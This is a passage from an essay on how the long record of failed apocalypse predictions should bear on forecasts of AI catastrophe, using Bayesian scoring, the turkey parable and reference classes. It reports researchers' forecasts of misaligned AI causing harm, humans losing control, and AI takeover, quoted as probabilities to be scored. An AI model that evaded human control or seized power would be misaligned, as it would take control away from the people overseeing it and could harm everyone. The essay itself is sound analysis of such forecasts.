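| 250 mg | 94% | 500 mg | 13% |
| 500 mg | 93% | 1,000 mg | 31% |

With every dose the patient survives, the doctor should become slightly less sure that the drug is dangerous. But each dose is still more dangerous than the last, partly because the dose goes up by more each time. If the patient somehow reached 1,900 mg, the doctor's credence that the drug is dangerous would be down to 49%, and the patient could fairly argue that the warnings were mistaken.

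Alexander thinks AI is a case like the drug and Castro. He is answering critics who say that safety researchers worried about AI models of one size, then about models ten times as large, and were wrong both times. He would be surprised if AI in 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, so he thinks the only question is when it will become dangerous.

That much is hard to deny, but it is far weaker than the claim that AI will kill everyone. Any drug, and even water, is lethal at some dose. People disagree about whether humanity dies out at some level of AI ability. Someone who doubts it can treat extinction by AI more like Penny's dictatorship, an event whose chance need not rise towards certainty.

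The rule of going back to one's own estimate also does not specify what that estimate should be. Castro's risk of death can be read from an actuarial table built from a very large number of deaths, but AI has no equivalent. Two readers who stop listening to the forecasters may go back to 0.5% and 20%, and both will have followed Alexander's advice. People who think the base rate makes the prior very low can therefore accept all of his arithmetic and still disagree with him about the prior, which his essay does not supply.

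### Mueller's objection to forecasts of 10%

If confident forecasters lose trust quickly and cautious ones slowly, forecasters can predict doom with less risk to their reputations by being cautious. Mueller, after listing a century of failed forecasts of war, makes this complaint about people who warn of AI. Morgenthau wrote of nuclear war that "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it", which damaged his credibility as time went by. Mueller calls today's alarmists "more cagey" and expects that, if humanity is still here in ten years, they will be free to "proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right".

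If everyone survives the next decade, a forecaster who put the chance of extinction in that period at 10% will have done worse than one who put it at zero, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 100%. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower scores are better. In this case, the forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and the one who said zero scores 0.

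Mueller is right, though, that the penalty is tiny. If we start out thinking that a 10% forecast and a 0% forecast are equally likely to be right, one decade without the event lowers our credence in the 10% forecast only to about 47%. Lowering it to 5% would take 28 such decades in a row, each with its own 10% forecast, which is too long to wait to find out whom to trust.

The problem is not the forecaster's fault, because someone who believes the chance is 10% cannot honestly offer a bolder number. It also helps people who rule out extinction, since they would still have a 90% chance of looking right at the end of the decade if the true chance of extinction were 10%. Because a 10% forecast can hardly fail, a decade of survival will give nobody a reason to believe the next one from the same person.

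The remedy is to score such forecasts in groups. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 30 unrelated events a probability of 10%. If those probabilities are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 4% chance that none will. If none did, credence in the forecaster over a rival who said zero every time would fall from 50% to 4%. Scoring in groups can also show that the rival did worse. If ten out of 100 such events happened, the forecaster's Brier scores would add up to 9 and the rival's to 10, where lower is better.

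A record that discredits forecasters has to cover different events. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people were giving AI catastrophe a chance of 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. But 30 researchers who each put extinction by 2036 at 10% have made 30 forecasts of one event. If it doesn't happen, trust in them will fall by about as much as if only one had made the forecast. Scoring these researchers properly would require their predictions about other events.

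### The wording of the Hubinger and Shlegeris forecasts

A scorer also needs to know exactly what the forecaster predicted. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as saying in September 2026, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." "It" is AI killing all humans, and the decade ends in September 2036. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

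Mueller writes of "a 10 percent chance", leaving out Hubinger's "greater than" sign. Hubinger gave only a minimum, so the 47% calculated above is the most trust he could keep after a quiet decade, starting from 50%. If his real figure is 30%, he would keep about 41%. Scoring him properly would require asking him for a specific number.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a different kind of forecast in November. Dellinger and Wennerberg both quote the full sentence, in which he saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would "prevent you from going about life normally". He said you might be dead, be enslaved, or suffer "collateral damage", for example from the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars.

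A war that AI helped to start, and that most people survived, could make Shlegeris's forecast come true, so he did not give humanity a 20% chance of dying out within a year. His forecast is easier to score than Hubinger's in that people could be left to confirm it if it came true, whereas nobody could ever confirm Hubinger's. But someone would have to decide whether AI misalignment was to blame for the war, which makes it harder to score in another respect.

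Shlegeris's forecast will also come due much sooner than Hubinger's. If a reader now thinks Shlegeris and someone who saw no risk are equally likely to be right, and life is still normal in November 2027, the probability that Shlegeris is the one who is right will fall from 50% to about 44%. If he then made the same forecast every year and nothing happened for ten years, it would fall to about 10%. An uneventful decade would lower the same probability for Hubinger far less, because he would have made only a single forecast of 10%.

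News reports can misattribute such forecasts within days. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes Shlegeris's sentence to Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, although the Dellinger article it cites attributes the sentence to Shlegeris. Anyone relying on the later article to judge forecasters' records would score the wrong person in November 2027.

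Christiano's own forecasts are about a third kind of event, humans losing control of AI. In September, Dellinger reports, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He also spoke of "something like a coin flip" within three years, but only if AI companies built as fast as they could, which he does not expect. If they build more slowly, survival will not count against that forecast.

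Some warnings cannot be scored. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in November that he was "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control" within 3 to 12 months. He gave no probability, so no outcome could show that he was wrong.

The forecast event may also be impossible to see. Mowshowitz distinguishes several meanings of "how much time is left", including the time until an AI with certain abilities arrives, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until a visible takeover and until everyone dies. The point of no return could pass without anyone noticing. If 2027 ended without a visible catastrophe, that would refute a forecast of mass death that year, but not a forecast of lost control.

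Mowshowitz also writes that "Past predictive failures are not what is important", and that the important thing is what happens next. This is reasonable advice for people who can assess the evidence on AI themselves. Others have to decide whom to trust, and past predictions are one of the few things they can check.

### Scoring the steps along the way

Forecasters who predict doom often also predict the events leading up to it, and those predictions can be checked sooner. *AI 2027* contained many of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario, which they had helped write, with what had happened by early 2026. On the quantitative measures, AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised in July to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

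The individual results were mixed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached the predicted $500 billion, but months late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and they had to make choices that affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February instead of about 65%. One of their original graphs also contained an error. Progress in the length of programming tasks AI could complete was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model implied. They reported both figures and published all the numerical predictions with their outcomes, so critics can redo the calculations.

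This is much more informative than the observation that AI has not killed anyone's family yet. It suggests that the forecasters expected AI to advance somewhat faster than it did, but got the direction and many of the details right. People like Camping, by contrast, made no predictions that could be checked other than the end of the world.

A good score on such predictions is still weaker evidence for doom than it may seem. A prediction helps show which of two people is right only if they expected different outcomes, and someone who thinks AI is harmless could easily have predicted that OpenAI would earn $20 billion. The predictions scored so far are also about how fast AI improves, so they do not test the claim that an AI much more capable than people would kill them.

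The next important result is due by the end of 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. If 2027 ends without such a system or such a slowdown, people should trust the group a good deal less on how fast AI is moving. If the system does arrive, people should trust the group somewhat more on this, but they will still have to judge on other grounds whether the system is likely to kill them.

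## The view that an unbroken record can end without warning: Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

Some people accept that every doom prediction has failed and that doomsayers deserve little trust, but still take no comfort from the record. They point out that we would also see a long run of failed predictions just before the first one came true. They usually illustrate this with a bird that a farmer feeds every day until he kills it.

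The idea goes back to Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he asked why we should expect bread to nourish us tomorrow just because it nourished us yesterday. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume attributed such inferences to habit, thought nobody could live without them, and did not want people to give them up.

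Hume's problem applies as much to the expectation that lunch will be harmless as to the expectation that the next doom prediction will fail, so by itself it is no reason to doubt one more than the other.

Bertrand Russell introduced the chicken in chapter 6 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, but the man who has fed the chicken all its life "at last wrings its neck instead". Russell thought "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken, and his discussion of the sun suggests what these views might be. If a large body hit the Earth and stopped its rotation, the sunrises would end, but the laws of motion and gravitation would still hold. Sunrises depend on certain conditions, and someone who knows the laws can say what would end them.

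Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, retold Russell's story with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007). People feed the turkey for a thousand days, and every meal makes it more confident of the next. They kill it just before Thanksgiving. Taleb points out that the turkey felt safest when it was in the most danger, and that its death did not surprise the butcher.

### The turkey's 99.9%

Suppose the turkey uses Laplace's rule of succession and counts each feeding as a success. It gives the next meal a probability of 2/3 after one feeding, 92% after ten and 99% after a hundred. On the morning the farmer kills it, after 1,000 feedings, its estimate is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%.

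On a weak reading, the story shows only that induction can fail. But the turkey's death does not prove that 99.9% was the wrong probability, since events with a probability of one in a thousand sometimes happen. Russell likewise says that someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, may reason soundly from that evidence that all swans are probably white, even though black swans exist. A turkey that expects food every morning will be right on 1,000 mornings out of 1,001. The rule also does not imply that the meals will go on forever.

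If the turkey story shows only that the improbable can happen, it doesn't weaken a careful version of the argument from failed predictions. In the invented record of 200 failures, Laplace's rule already gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, and replying "that's what the turkey thought" gives no reason to change that figure. The reply works against people who say that doom is impossible, but Briggs, for example, never said so.

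On a stronger reading, a record supports a forecast only while the causes that produced it stay the same. The farmer fed the turkey because he meant to eat or sell it, so the feeding was always going to stop. Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, but the turkey's chance of a meal was close to 100% for a thousand days and then dropped to zero. More feedings could not have corrected that false assumption.

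Suppose the turkey considers two possibilities. It may live in a sanctuary, where people will feed it for many years, or on a farm, where they will feed it for exactly 1,000 days and then kill it. Both hypotheses predict 1,000 feedings, so the feedings have a Bayes factor of 1 and cannot help the turkey tell which is true. If it gave the farm a credence of 10% on the first day, it should still do so on the last. Its chance of dying that day is then 10%, about a hundred times what Laplace's rule gives. (If it did not know the farm's schedule, each meal would count slightly against the farm, much as each survived dose did in Alexander's drug example.)

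The turkey has to have thought of the farm, though, and to have some reason to give it 10%. The same is true for doom predictions. Let c be the probability that the causes have changed so much that the old record no longer applies, and q the probability that the new prediction is true if they have. Then

probability of doom = (1 − c) × 1/202 + c × q

| Probability that the causes have changed (c) | Probability of doom if they have (q) | Overall probability of doom |
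|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A fairly modest suspicion that the causes have changed can therefore raise the probability several times over. But the last row shows that change alone is not enough, because the world may be very different from the one in which the earlier predictions failed and still be no more dangerous. Anyone who cites the turkey to discount the record has to name a change and explain why it makes disaster more likely.

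### Reasons to expect a change

The online essay *Memetic Judo #1*, written to help people answer those who dismiss AI safety advocates as doomsday prophets, concedes that the argument from failed predictions is valid but considers it weak. One reason it gives is that our age is so unstable that our grandparents would barely recognise the world today. This instability is a reason to trust all long-range forecasts less, including reassuring ones, but it does not show that the next surprise will be fatal.

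A more specific reason, which the essay takes from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, is that technology is becoming more destructive. Leahy compares technologies by their "blast radius". A sword can do more harm than a club, an accident at a TNT factory could flatten a city block, and nuclear weapons could wipe out many cities. If the largest radius keeps growing, it will eventually cover the whole Earth, and a single accident could then cause a global catastrophe.

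This does identify a difference between the past and the present. For most of history, nobody had the means to kill everyone, so any prediction that people would do so was bound to fail, however reckless they were. Those failures are therefore little evidence of what happens once people have the means. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make a similar distinction in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They estimate that natural events sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They infer this from how late the Earth formed, because if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. But they warn that the estimate does not in general cover disasters that only new technologies make possible, such as nuclear annihilation or extinction through engineered microbes.

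Still, the blast radius is only how much damage an accident could do, and a forecast also needs the probability of the accident. For example, large nuclear arsenals have existed for decades without a nuclear war. *Memetic Judo #1* says there are "strong indicators" that powerful AI could destroy the world, probably by accident, but it leaves the reader to look up the evidence. Leahy's comparison is a good reason to raise c in the formula above, but it does much less to settle q.

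Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, collects cases in which people relied on the past for too long. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox tweeted that the new coronavirus would not become a deadly pandemic. Income per person was nearly flat for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, and has grown exponentially in the 250 years since. Zucker accepts that expecting no great change is usually sensible, but thinks this default fails when people face something with no real precedent.

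The Industrial Revolution fits this description well. Somebody in 1700 with perfect records of past incomes would have had a very long run of evidence for the wrong conclusion. Covid is a poorer example, because there had been many earlier pandemics and people who dismissed the virus did not use that record. Zucker also does not say how often the default was right, so the cases show only that it can fail badly.

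### Replies to the turkey

Most unbroken records continue, at least for the next case. Even the turkey's record lasted a thousand days before it ended. People tell the story because the record ended, and they don't write parables about records that continue, such as bread that keeps being nourishing. Someone who used the story to predict that every long record was about to end would usually be wrong.

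Without a reason to expect a change, the story would count against ordinary predictions from experience, such as that a plane will land safely or a floor will hold. It would also count against AI forecasts, which rely heavily on past trends in AI ability, and against Leahy's argument, which extrapolates from clubs and bombs to something larger. If past records were worthless, these forecasts would lose their support along with the reassuring ones. The sensible conclusion is that each induction depends on facts about its subject, which is close to Norton's view.

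The turkey's record also differs in kind from the record of failed doom predictions. The turkey counted feedings, and nobody had warned it of anything, while people who cite failed doom predictions are counting warnings. The two cases would be alike if one bird had announced every morning that the farmer was about to kill them all. After a thousand false alarms, the other birds would have good reason to ignore that bird, but the farmer's plans would be the same as before.

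Another difference favours those who rely on the record of failed predictions. The farmer fed the turkey to kill it, so the feedings were part of the cause of its death, and a turkey that understood farming would have found them alarming. The failure of a comet scare does not help cause an AI disaster. A closer match for the feedings would be the years in which people have used AI systems without serious harm. The turkey story would be a fair reply to someone who concluded from those years that much more powerful systems will also be safe.

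A record of past predictions could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to write it down. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, concludes that failed predictions should reassure us very little, and Tegmark and Bostrom say the same about the Earth's long survival. A commenter called Toby disagrees, and imagines somebody flipping a coin of unknown bias hundreds of times. Heads stands for a catastrophe, and if it comes up there is some chance that the person paints a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the bias would suggest. But they should still estimate the bias from the heads they saw, because the tile is more likely to stay blue if the coin rarely lands heads. The reply in the thread is that people can see a red tile, whereas nobody can observe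 their own extinction. Toby accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should change the calculation, and the two never agree. Even if Toby is wrong, Cold Button Issues' argument removes a reason for comfort without giving a reason to expect extinction. It also doesn't apply to predictions of famine or world war, because many people would have survived to report that those had come true.

### A rule that is right 99.9% of the time

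Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* explains why it can be a mistake to trust a rule for its almost perfect record, whatever the causes of that record. Mowshowitz quotes the essay's examples at length in *Rock is Strong* and then argues with them.

Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Every so often the guard hears a noise, and it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking and assumes it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander says the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

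Suppose that one noise in 1,000 comes from a robber and the rest come from the wind. A lazy guard who ignores every noise is right 99.9% of the time. A more careful guard raises the alarm for 90% of robbers but also for 5% of gusts of wind. Over 1,000 noises, he gives about 50 false alarms and is right only 95% of the time. Yet his alarm has a Bayes factor of 18 and raises the probability of a robber from 0.1% to 1.8%, which may well be enough to justify a look. The lazy guard's report that all is well has a Bayes factor of 1, because he would have said so in any case.

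The rule that doom predictions always fail has the same defect. Someone who relies on it will reject the next prediction whether it is true or false, so their rejection gives no further evidence to a listener who already knows the record. Twenty newspaper columns that apply the rule give that listener no more evidence than one.

Another of Alexander's examples is closer to doom predictions. A queen rules an island with a volcano that has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes tell her that the lava looks strange. Others belong to a secret cult and consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". In most years the cultists look like the better scientists. If the queen keeps only the advisers with the fewest errors, she will soon have only cultists, and she will learn nothing from their agreement beyond the one in 1,000 chance she started with.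 If she mistakes their agreement for independent evidence, she may even think the risk is lower than that.

Mowshowitz thinks the rocks are more useful than Alexander suggests. A guard who would otherwise treat every noise as an even chance of robbery does better to start out 99.9% sure that there is no robbery, as long as he changes his mind when he hears smashing or shouts of "Stop! Thief!" Mowshowitz also defends the doctor in Alexander's essay who tells every patient that it's nothing. By his figures, she sees 160,000 patients in forty years and misses three cancers, two of them curable. That is one preventable death for every 80,000 patients, and she spares many of the others unnecessary tests and treatment.

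This is a good defence of starting from the record, but it doesn't refute Alexander's main point. The rock gives a reasonable prior, but its owner has to get any information about the exception from somewhere else. The doctor's case also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ignoring a one-in-80,000 risk may be sensible when the possible loss is one patient and the tests do some harm of their own. If the possible loss is everyone, checking is worthwhile at a much smaller probability, even though the check is no more likely to find anything.

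### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has a recent, real example of a long run of failures that ended. The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, writes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

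Some of the people who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis were eminent. Louis de Branges released a proof in 2004, to general disbelief. Xian-Jin Li, a former student of de Branges who had doubted that proof, announced his own in 2008. Elwes (2008), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, advised that "the sensible money's got to be firmly on 'not'", and the proof did fail. Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, claimed a proof at 89, and it also failed. Cook, in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, reports receiving many simple proofs from readers within a few days of writing about Atiyah's, and assuming all came from cranks.

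Experts did not expect a proof in 2026 either. In May, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen" (Howlett, 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*). That summer, Anthropic asked its AI model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a new partial result after trying 650 ideas that did not work. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view, such approaches offered "no pathway" to the hypothesis itself.

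On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

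Forecasters had been far off. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as recently as July and to about 2035 just before the announcement. Asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Another claimed proof appeared on the same day. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI found problems in it within hours. Anyone judging only by the record would have given both claims the same tiny chance of being right. The record was a good reason to doubt both before anyone had checked them, but only checking could show that one was right.

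The run also ended for a reason. AI had become much better at mathematics, and there were earlier signs of this, including the partial result in August. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November, so the end came quickly but with some warning. People who looked only at the long history of failure, or at the limits of the methods then in use, missed how fast the causes were changing. This supports the strong reading of the turkey example.

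This does not mean that the record of failed doom predictions is about to end too. The failed proofs were evidence that the problem was hard and that people often fooled themselves, but not that a proof was impossible, and skilled mathematicians kept looking for one. Doom predictions are not attempts to bring about doom, so there is no similar reason to expect that one will eventually come true.

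Also, people remember this example because the run ended. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* suggests another, Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody could prove until Andrew Wiles did. By contrast, inventors have failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and they will keep failing because the laws of physics rule it out. All three records looked much the same while the failures lasted. They differed in whether anything made success impossible, which nobody could learn by counting failures.

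The end of one record can also make people too quick to expect others to end. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the proof, the prediction market price on P versus NP, another famous open problem, being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. Some increase made sense because the same improvement in AI bears on both problems. That reasoning does not apply to comet scares or prophecies, which failed for reasons that AI has not changed.

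The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees the proof as a more direct warning. He says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, and he fears that methods able to prove it could also make AI better at improving AI. His argument is about what AI can now do, so it would be no stronger or weaker if nobody had ever published a false proof or a false prophecy.

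## How many trials the record contains and which prior to use

The description of the invented record specifies 200 trials. Real records don't specify a number, so people who agree about every failed prediction can still disagree about how many trials the failures amount to. They can also start from different priors. Depending on these two choices, the same kind of calculation can give a new doom prediction a probability of one in five or one in 40,000.

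### Catalogues of failed predictions

The best-known catalogue, Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for apocalyptic events, has about 180 entries whose dates have passed, starting with a Jewish sect that took the revolt of 66–70 against Rome for the final battle. Volunteers add the entries, so the list's length depends on their interests as well as on the number of predictions. The Daily Friend column *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021) counted 190 forecasts on this list and another 53 on Wikipedia's separate list for the Second Coming. Some preachers appear on both lists, so adding the totals would count them twice.

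The list is about as long as the invented record, but many entries are doubtful as trials. The theologian Emanuel Swedenborg claimed that the Last Judgement took place in 1757 in the spiritual world, so nobody could check his claim. Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to the Christ child on 19 October 1814. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in the journal *Science* that, if population kept growing as it had in the past, it would become infinite on about 13 November 2026. Population followed their curve until 1993, but since it cannot become infinite, it is hard to say what would count as a success.

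The list also includes few of the fears that most resemble the fear of AI. It omits Ehrlich's predictions of famine and the warnings of Wells and Schell. Most of its predictions of nuclear war come from religious leaders and self-described prophets.

Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021) is a more systematic catalogue, covering predictions of climate catastrophe. A summary of their work, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), puts the total at 79 since the first Earth Day in 1970. The 48 that had expired by the end of 2020 were all wrong. Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other forecasters do, and that forecasts that mention it have a smaller presence online. Anyone who compiles a catalogue from forecasts that are easy to find will therefore tend to include too many confident ones.

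Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for technology in general. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked several people in AI safety whether they knew of a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. None did, and the writer proposed spending up to $20,000 on researchers to make one. It would record, among other things, whether the people who gave each warning were building the technology themselves and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time.

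The existing collections serve other purposes. Pessimists Archive gathers old press clippings about technophobia and moral panics, with support from organisations that want to defend technological progress, so it has little reason to include warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos. According to Michet, in *Someone collected a bunch of historical techno-optimist news coverage in one place*, a researcher named Łukasik built an archive of over-optimistic coverage partly in reaction to Pessimists Archive. Neither archive can show how often warnings come true, because each collects only one kind of mistake. A historian on the funding site Manifund has proposed a searchable collection of texts on AI as a threat to human existence. It would cover only AI, and the historian was still asking for $5,000 to write the full proposal.

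Some of the panics people cite may never have happened. Another writer on the same forum looked into a venture capitalist's remark that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one killed a lineman in public. But the writer found nobody who had expected either technology to end the world.

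When researchers have checked old warnings about smaller dangers one by one, many have turned out to be right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who studied 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. With a generation's hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or campaigners. Hyped warnings were as likely to be true as the rest.

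Applied to Mazur's cases, the rule of succession gives the next warning a 19/33 probability, or 58%, of being right. None of the cases was a doom prediction, so this figure can't be used to estimate the chance that the world will end. But an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had picked the cases because they were controversial, not because the warnings had failed. People who compile lists of failed dooms look only for failures, so the success rate in such a list is always zero. This selection doesn't distort the count of successful extinction predictions, since everyone knows there have been none. It matters a great deal once the list includes famines, wars and other disasters that people can survive.

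Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which critics said that regulators had acted on a false alarm. They found 88, but only four were in fact false alarms: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. Critics had listed acid rain as a scare, for example, although it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States.

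Their standard for a false positive was strict, so the other 84 alarms look better than they were. An alarm counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger did not exist. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism is false, but it is not among the four false positives because no regulator acted on it. Still, anyone who had copied the 88 cases from the critics' books would have wrongly recorded dozens of them as failures.

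### From 200 predictions to three

Even after a historian has removed the misquotations and hoaxes, the remaining entries may not be separate trials. The clearest examples are movements that set a new date whenever the old one passed. In the United States, followers of the Baptist preacher William Miller saw four dates for Christ's return pass in eighteen months. Miller had calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 21 March 1844, and some of his followers expected it on 28 April 1843 or at the end of that year. When March 1844 passed, they settled on 22 October, and that failure became known as the Great Disappointment.

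Suppose an onlooker starts with a 10% credence that Miller's way of reading scripture works. The onlooker thinks that even if it does, each date has only a 50% chance of being right, because Miller or his followers may have made an arithmetic mistake. The four failures lower the credence from 10% to 5.3%, 2.7%, 1.4% and finally 0.7%. Miller deserves to lose most of his credibility, but the failures are evidence only against his method. Another hundred failed dates would bring the credence practically to zero and still be no evidence about a forecast that somebody reached in a different way.

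Predictions throughout Wikipedia's list depend on one another in this way. About a dozen entries come from the Millerites and the movements that grew out of them, including the Jehovah's Witnesses. Camping set six of the dates, and after his prediction for 21 May 2011 failed, another group added 1,600 days to that date and announced the end for 7 October 2015. The new prediction hardly counts as a separate trial, even though a different group made it.

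Predictions can also depend on one another even if the people who made them never met. The list has 17 entries for the year 2000, from people including a thirteenth-century theologian, Isaac Newton and several modern psychics, and they all failed together when that year passed uneventfully.

The number of trials therefore depends on what a person counts as one trial. The table's counts of 200 predictions, 20 traditions and three comparable cases are all invented, and its probabilities are calculated from them using the rule of succession.

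| What counts as a trial | Failures | Probability that the next one comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Each dated prediction | 200 | 0.5% |
| Each independent tradition | 20 | 4.5% |
| Each comparable technological danger | 3 | 20% |

Values between the first two rows are possible too. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they question several members of one household, and they reduce the size of the sample according to how alike the answers are. For 200 predictions in 20 traditions of ten each, their formula gives

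effective number of trials = 200 / (1 + 9r)

where r is the correlation between outcomes within a tradition. If r is 0, there are 200 trials, and if r is 1, there are 20. If r is 0.5, there are about 36, and the rule of succession gives the next prediction about 2.6%. Statisticians would normally estimate r by checking whether the successes cluster in some households more than in others. A record with no successes makes that impossible, so the only way to judge r is to find out how the forecasters arrived at their dates.

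Someone could easily get down to three trials in a different way, by leaving out every past prediction that does not resemble the new one. Palladium names only a handful of technological dooms before AI. A commenter on the proposal for a dataset thought the closest match was "grey goo", the fear in the early 2000s that tiny self-copying machines would get out of control. Nuclear war and global warming are also candidates, but both dangers still exist, so it is doubtful whether those trials are over.

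The resulting 20% matches Alexander's lower figure of one in five mostly because of the uniform prior. Laplace's rule gives 50% before there are any cases, and three failures are too few to lower that very far. A still narrower class might contain only predictions that AI would destroy humanity by a date that has now passed. The writer who investigated the train panics asked publicly for examples and received none that met an admittedly high standard. With no trials, the probability would return to 50%. Small reference classes need a better prior than Laplace's, because under his rule excluding a failed prediction as not comparable raises the probability without providing any evidence of danger.

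Some predicted disasters didn't happen because people prevented them, and leaving those cases out lowers the count. For example, many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have misread the year 2000. Programmers worked on this Y2K bug for more than a decade, governments spent billions, and the date passed quietly. Wikipedia's list includes it as a failed apocalypse, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions it among the possible false alarms that the European Environment Agency might study. But if the repairs prevented the trouble, the lack of trouble doesn't show what unrepaired computers would have done. Someone who asks how dangerous AI would be without precautions should leave such cases out. Removing ten of 200 failures raises the probability only from 0.50% to 0.52%, but removing one of three raises it from 20%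 to 25%, and removing two raises it to 33%. Someone who asks whether AI will kill everyone has a reason to keep them in, since people may act on this warning too.

### Counting years instead of predictions

We can avoid the argument over what counts as a prediction by counting the years humanity has survived, which don't depend on how many people predicted doom. A version of Laplace's rule can then convert that count into the probability of a disaster in the next decade.

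The obvious version gives contradictory answers. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next decade will also be quiet is 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials of a year each. He multiplies the probabilities of ten more quiet years, each slightly higher than the one before:

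11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

Byron's answer is 52% and Ada's is 67%, though both have seen the same evidence. Dividing the decade into N periods gives an answer of (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is 50.2% for 120 months.

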